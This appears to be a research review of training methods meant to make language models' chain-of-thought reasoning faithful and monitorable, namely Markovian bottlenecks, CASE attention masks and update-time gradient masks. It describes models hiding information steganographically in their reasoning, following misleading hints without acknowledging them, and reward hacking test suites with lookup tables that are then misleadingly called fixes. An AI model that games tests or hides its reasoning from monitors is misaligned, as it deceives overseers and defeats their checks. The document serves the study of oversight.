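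Two results suggest that the unrestricted model also relied heavily on its reasoning. When Viteri and colleagues replaced only digits in the reasoning, the two models' losses differed by 0.5 points on average, although the unrestricted model could have checked the numbers against the question. On the 15-number sums, where the model needs its running totals whether or not it can see the question, replacing 20% of the characters eliminated about half of the right answers in both models.

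*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for "maximally serial" tasks, which require a long series of dependent steps. Replacing the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on its content lowers any transformer's accuracy to the level it could reach without reasoning, however it was trained. On such tasks, a model has to use its written steps even without a bottleneck. A bottleneck makes the most difference on easier tasks, where the model could answer from the question alone.

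### Information hidden in the text

A bottleneck guarantees that the answer comes from the text, but the text may not mean what it appears to mean. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and store it in the text as a code only it can read, such as an odd choice of words. It could also encode the question in the text and solve the problem when it writes the answer.

Viteri and colleagues give several reasons to think this is unlikely. In one experiment, the model had to predict the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article from 50 tokens of its own notes, which is too little room to copy the target. A short answer would fit in the notes, but they argue that the model can't solve hard problems before it starts to write. The KL penalty also discourages strange wording.

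One test of the idea was to give Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2. As Llama's training went on, all three became better at predicting the right answer from its reasoning. GPT-2 is an old, weak model that probably couldn't decode anything sophisticated, so the useful information seems to be in plain language.

But this result doesn't show that the steps produced the answer. After training, Llama's reasoning on the frog problem ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more, and its reasoning on a sum includes the sentence "The answer is 761." GPT-2 could do well by copying these answers. Llama may even have computed the answer before writing a correct derivation. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's computation.

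The argument from limited computation is also weakest for easy questions, where a model can know the answer before it writes anything. It is generally easier for models to learn to hide a value they already know than to learn to reason in hidden form, according to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026).

A simpler way around the bottleneck, which needs no code, is for the model to copy the question into its reasoning and solve it when it answers. Ann's problem is short enough to fit into 100 tokens several times. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model's notes on an article about cell death consisted largely of a "Compressed text" that repeated the article's opening. Anyone reading the notes can see the copying, but they can't learn from it how the model used the copied text.

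### Hiding the question from the answer: CASE

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined an attention mask with training on altered examples to prevent answers that contradict the model's own reasoning. In one example, the question is what students can learn just by observing two fossils. A model trained with a competing method wrote that the exact age can't be determined, then chose "the exact age of the fossils".

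CASE trains a single model on four sets of examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the original and altered reasoning. With Ann's question, the sets would look like this:

| Set | Question | Reasoning | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ann pays with a 20-dollar note | 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 |
| Altered reasoning | the same | 20 − 15 = 5 | 5 |
| Biased question | the same, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is 5" | 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 |
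| Empty question | removed | 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 |

With z for the question, x for the reasoning and y for the answer, and a prime for an altered version, the total loss is

−log P(x | z) − log P(y | z, x) − log P(y′ | z, x′) − log P(y | z′, x) − log P(y | ∅, x)

The first two terms come from the standard set, where the model learns to write both the reasoning and the answer. In the other sets it learns only the answer, so the training doesn't teach it to write false reasoning. As in FRODO, a model that ignored the reasoning couldn't do well on both the standard and the altered examples. The biased questions teach the model to ignore a misleading suggestion, and the empty questions teach it to answer from the reasoning alone.

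After training, the model writes its reasoning normally, but when it generates the answer, the mask sets the attention scores from answer tokens to question tokens to minus infinity in every layer and head. This makes the corresponding attention weights zero. On multiple-choice tasks, the mask hides the question but leaves the options visible. On StrategyQA, it hides only 80% of the question's tokens, so that the model still has some information about which statement to judge.

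Wang and colleagues define a chain of thought as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the visible text. The mask guarantees the weaker condition that the question affects the answer only through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens and whatever part of the prompt remains visible. They acknowledge that those states still hold information about the question, and they count the influence of that information as passing through the reasoning. The mediator is therefore the hidden states rather than the text. In Ann's case, a masked model that answers 8 after a sentence about the price of pens would satisfy the weaker condition but not the definition.

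They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, running the filler-token and early-answering tests and measuring the indirect and direct effects. Here the filler-token score and both effects are the share of answers that change after the intervention. Higher is better on every measure except the direct effect, where lower is better.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four measures, with the direct effect first subtracted from 1. CASE had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, on average 37% above the best competing method. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 70.3% for the untrained models.

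### How much of CASE's improvement the mask guarantees

Wang and colleagues also tested the training and the mask separately. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets were:

| Questions | Version | Accuracy (%) | Filler tokens | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Original | 92.2 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| ARC-Easy | Training only | 94.6 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
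| ARC-Easy | Mask only | 93.4 | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| ARC-Easy | Both | 94.4 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |
| StrategyQA | Original | 60.8 | 0.708 | 0.324 | 0.612 | 0.382 |
| StrategyQA | Training only | 71.8 | 0.326 | 0.222 | 0.992 | 0.226 |
| StrategyQA | Mask only | 61.0 | 0.706 | 0.588 | 0.636 | 0.470 |
| StrategyQA | Both | 76.6 | 0.930 | 0.679 | 0.834 | 0.480 |

On ARC-Easy, the mask alone raises the filler-token score from 0.042 to 0.610, nearly all of the improvement. The paper's description of the test doesn't specify whether the mask stays on when dots replace the reasoning. The mask almost certainly stays on, because it doesn't change the model's weights, so without it the mask-only version would be identical to the original model.

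The high score then follows from the mask itself. With the question hidden and the reasoning replaced by dots, the model has little information for choosing between the options. A random guess among four options would differ from the original answer about 75% of the time, not far above the observed 61%. The model may get some help from the wording of the options, or from hidden states at the dots that carry results of processing the question. Dots can also affect the answer in other ways. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, stopping filler tokens from attending to one another reduced accuracy more than hiding the question from them did. The same objection applies to early answering, and to CASE's good scores on datasets it wasn't trained on, because the mask is in place there too.

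The results without the mask are a better guide to what the model learned, and they are mixed. Training alone lowered the filler-token score in 8 of the 12 combinations. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the score fell from 0.542 to 0.044, so the trained model almost always gave the same answer without its reasoning. But training also raised the indirect effect and lowered the direct effect in all 12 combinations. When the question and the reasoning disagreed, the trained models followed the reasoning more often. This improvement is narrow, because the same model and prompt produced the altered reasoning for both training and testing.

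The near-zero direct effect on ARC-Easy is hard to interpret because the description of the test doesn't say whether the model recomputed the hidden states at the reasoning tokens after each change of question. If it did, those states could pass on the new question but almost never changed the answer. That would be evidence that the hidden-state path matters little on this task, and it could be the most interesting result in the paper. If the researchers kept the original states, the new question had no way to reach the answer, so the result is not evidence either way.

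On StrategyQA, the training raised the direct effect, which it was meant to lower, in two of the three models. The effect rose from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen, and fell from 0.224 to 0.178 for the third model. The fifth of the question that remains visible doesn't seem to explain the increases, because hiding more of the question made the direct effect larger. When Wang and colleagues varied the hidden share from none to all with Llama, the effect went from 0.226 to 0.650. They suggest that a model that can't see enough of the question has trouble keeping to the right decision.

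When the mask hides the whole question, changing the question can affect the answer only through the states at the reasoning tokens. A direct effect of 0.650 might reflect this influence, since random guessing on a true-or-false question would change only about half of the answers. However, the filler-token scores on StrategyQA are also too high for guessing, reaching 0.998 for Qwen with CASE. Many of these "changed" answers were probably not valid answers, and some of the 65% may also have been invalid.

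Wang and colleagues also compared their mask with a text bottleneck. After the trained Llama model had written its reasoning, they deleted the question and had the model answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8% on ARC-Easy and from 86.8% to 85.6% on ARC-Challenge. The written reasoning was evidently enough to answer most of these questions.

By their measures, though, deleting the question was much less faithful than masking it, with a direct effect on ARC-Easy of 0.202 rather than 0.002. This is hard to explain, because changing the question shouldn't change the answer if the prompt no longer contains the question. Perhaps the test put the question back or changed the options as well. Until someone explains the 0.202, the comparison is a poor reason to prefer masking.

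### Restricting the model only while it learns

Jia and colleagues took a lighter approach. Their models write responses and earn rewards with the whole prompt in view, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and have the same access after training. The restriction applies only when the program calculates how to change the weights. They tried four versions:

- **Update mask:** answer tokens can't attend to the prompt during this calculation. The model therefore learns from a slightly different computation than the one that produced its response.
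- **Gradient mask:** the computation stays the same, but no learning signal passes through the connections from answer to prompt, so training can't directly strengthen them.
- **CoT-only gradients:** only the reasoning tokens contribute to the change in the weights.
- **Adversarial perturbation (FACT):** the program shifts every number in the prompt's vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the shifted version. This makes the prompt a less reliable source.

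These methods make the model less likely to learn to use the direct path from question to answer, but none of them removes it. Even this effect isn't guaranteed, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from the reasoning tokens also changes how it processes the prompt.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved multiplication and division problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned the guessed number in its reasoning. All four methods made the model mention the number much more often. CoT-only gradients also clearly raised accuracy on problems where the guess was wrong.

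Counting mentions is a crude way to measure honesty, because the program checked only whether the guessed number appeared in the reasoning. A model that worked out the right answer on its own would write that number whenever the guess was correct. A model that followed the guess would also write it if it stated its answer at the end of its reasoning. Both would count as mentions, even though neither model wrote that the guess had influenced its answer.

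A second test is more convincing. Jia and colleagues changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the answer probabilities:

score = (shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

If changing the reasoning shifts the probabilities by 0.6 and changing the prompt shifts them by 0.2, the score is 0.5. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, which means the answer came to depend mainly on the prompt. With the two masks and CoT-only gradients, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT's results were less consistent. The models had full access to the prompt during this test, so the improvement isn't guaranteed by construction, unlike CASE's filler-token score.

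### Reward hacking that readers can see

The second experiment gave models faulty programs to repair and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. A model could earn the reward without repairing anything by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. In an example from the paper, the prompt included an instruction not to do this.

Every version of Gemma 3 4B learned the trick, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a second, hidden set. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the models almost never included the lookup table in their reasoning. They included it much more often after training with the other three methods, most reliably with CoT-only gradients. The pattern was the same when a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the trick, and when the experiment was repeated with a 12-billion-parameter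 model.

This would help someone monitoring the model, although the models didn't explicitly describe the trick. In the paper's example, the model trained with CoT-only gradients writes that the program doesn't handle empty or single-line input, then presents the lookup table as "a corrected version". That description is misleading, but the code reveals the trick because the model drafted its answer in the reasoning.

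Such drafts may also inflate the scores that Jia and colleagues use as their main evidence of faithfulness. They found that the reasoning's share of the gradient generally rose with the three successful methods, and a second model could predict the answer more confidently from the reasoning. Both results are likely when the reasoning contains a copy of the answer. A draft also lengthens the reasoning, which by itself tends to raise the reasoning's share of the gradient.

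The third experiment tested whether the benefits extend to a situation absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a large set of maths problems, without hints. They compared ordinary training with just one alternative, CoT-only gradients, because the two masks need too much computation on long responses. Then they added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems.

The two models were about equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. But with ordinary training, responses that followed a hint became less and less likely to reflect it in their reasoning. With CoT-only gradients, about 90% of these responses reflected the hint implicitly, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady. The explicit rate is the better evidence, because a response that follows a hint will probably contain the hinted number anyway.

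CoT-only gradients therefore improved reporting without making the model harder to mislead. Jia and colleagues say this too, and describe the main benefit as making shortcuts easier to audit. That still helps a monitor, provided the reasoning also reveals shortcuts nobody thought to test for.

### Checking these methods with hidden-state interventions

None of the three papers reports replacing the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. Viteri and colleagues corrupted text, and Wang and colleagues changed the text or the question. Jia and colleagues came closest by blocking attention between the answer and other parts of the response. However, one of those blocks is the same as the update mask, so it isn't an independent check on a model trained with that mask.

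The most informative test would put the same reasoning after two questions with different answers and swap the states at the reasoning tokens, as in Ann's example. The result would mean something different for each method:

| Method | Access during the test | What the swap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian training | Text only | Nothing, because identical text produces identical states |
| Markovian training | Question restored | Whether the trained model goes back to storing unwritten information when it can |
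| CASE | Mask on | How much of the question reaches the answer without appearing in the words |
| Update-time methods | Full prompt | Whether the answer has come to depend on the written reasoning or on unwritten information stored beside it |

The last case matters most for monitoring. A model whose answers depend more on its reasoning tokens would score well on Jia and colleagues' gradient measures whichever of the two it uses, but a monitor can see only the written part.

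A drop in accuracy after the swap would not be enough to show that the question reaches the answer by an unwritten path, because these models may have become more fragile in general. Control patches like those of Sathyanarayanan and colleagues would help rule this out, and so would requiring the model to give the second question's answer, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane do. If a CASE model with its mask on gave that answer after such a swap, with the wording of the reasoning unchanged, the question would have reached the answer by the one unwritten path that the mask leaves open.
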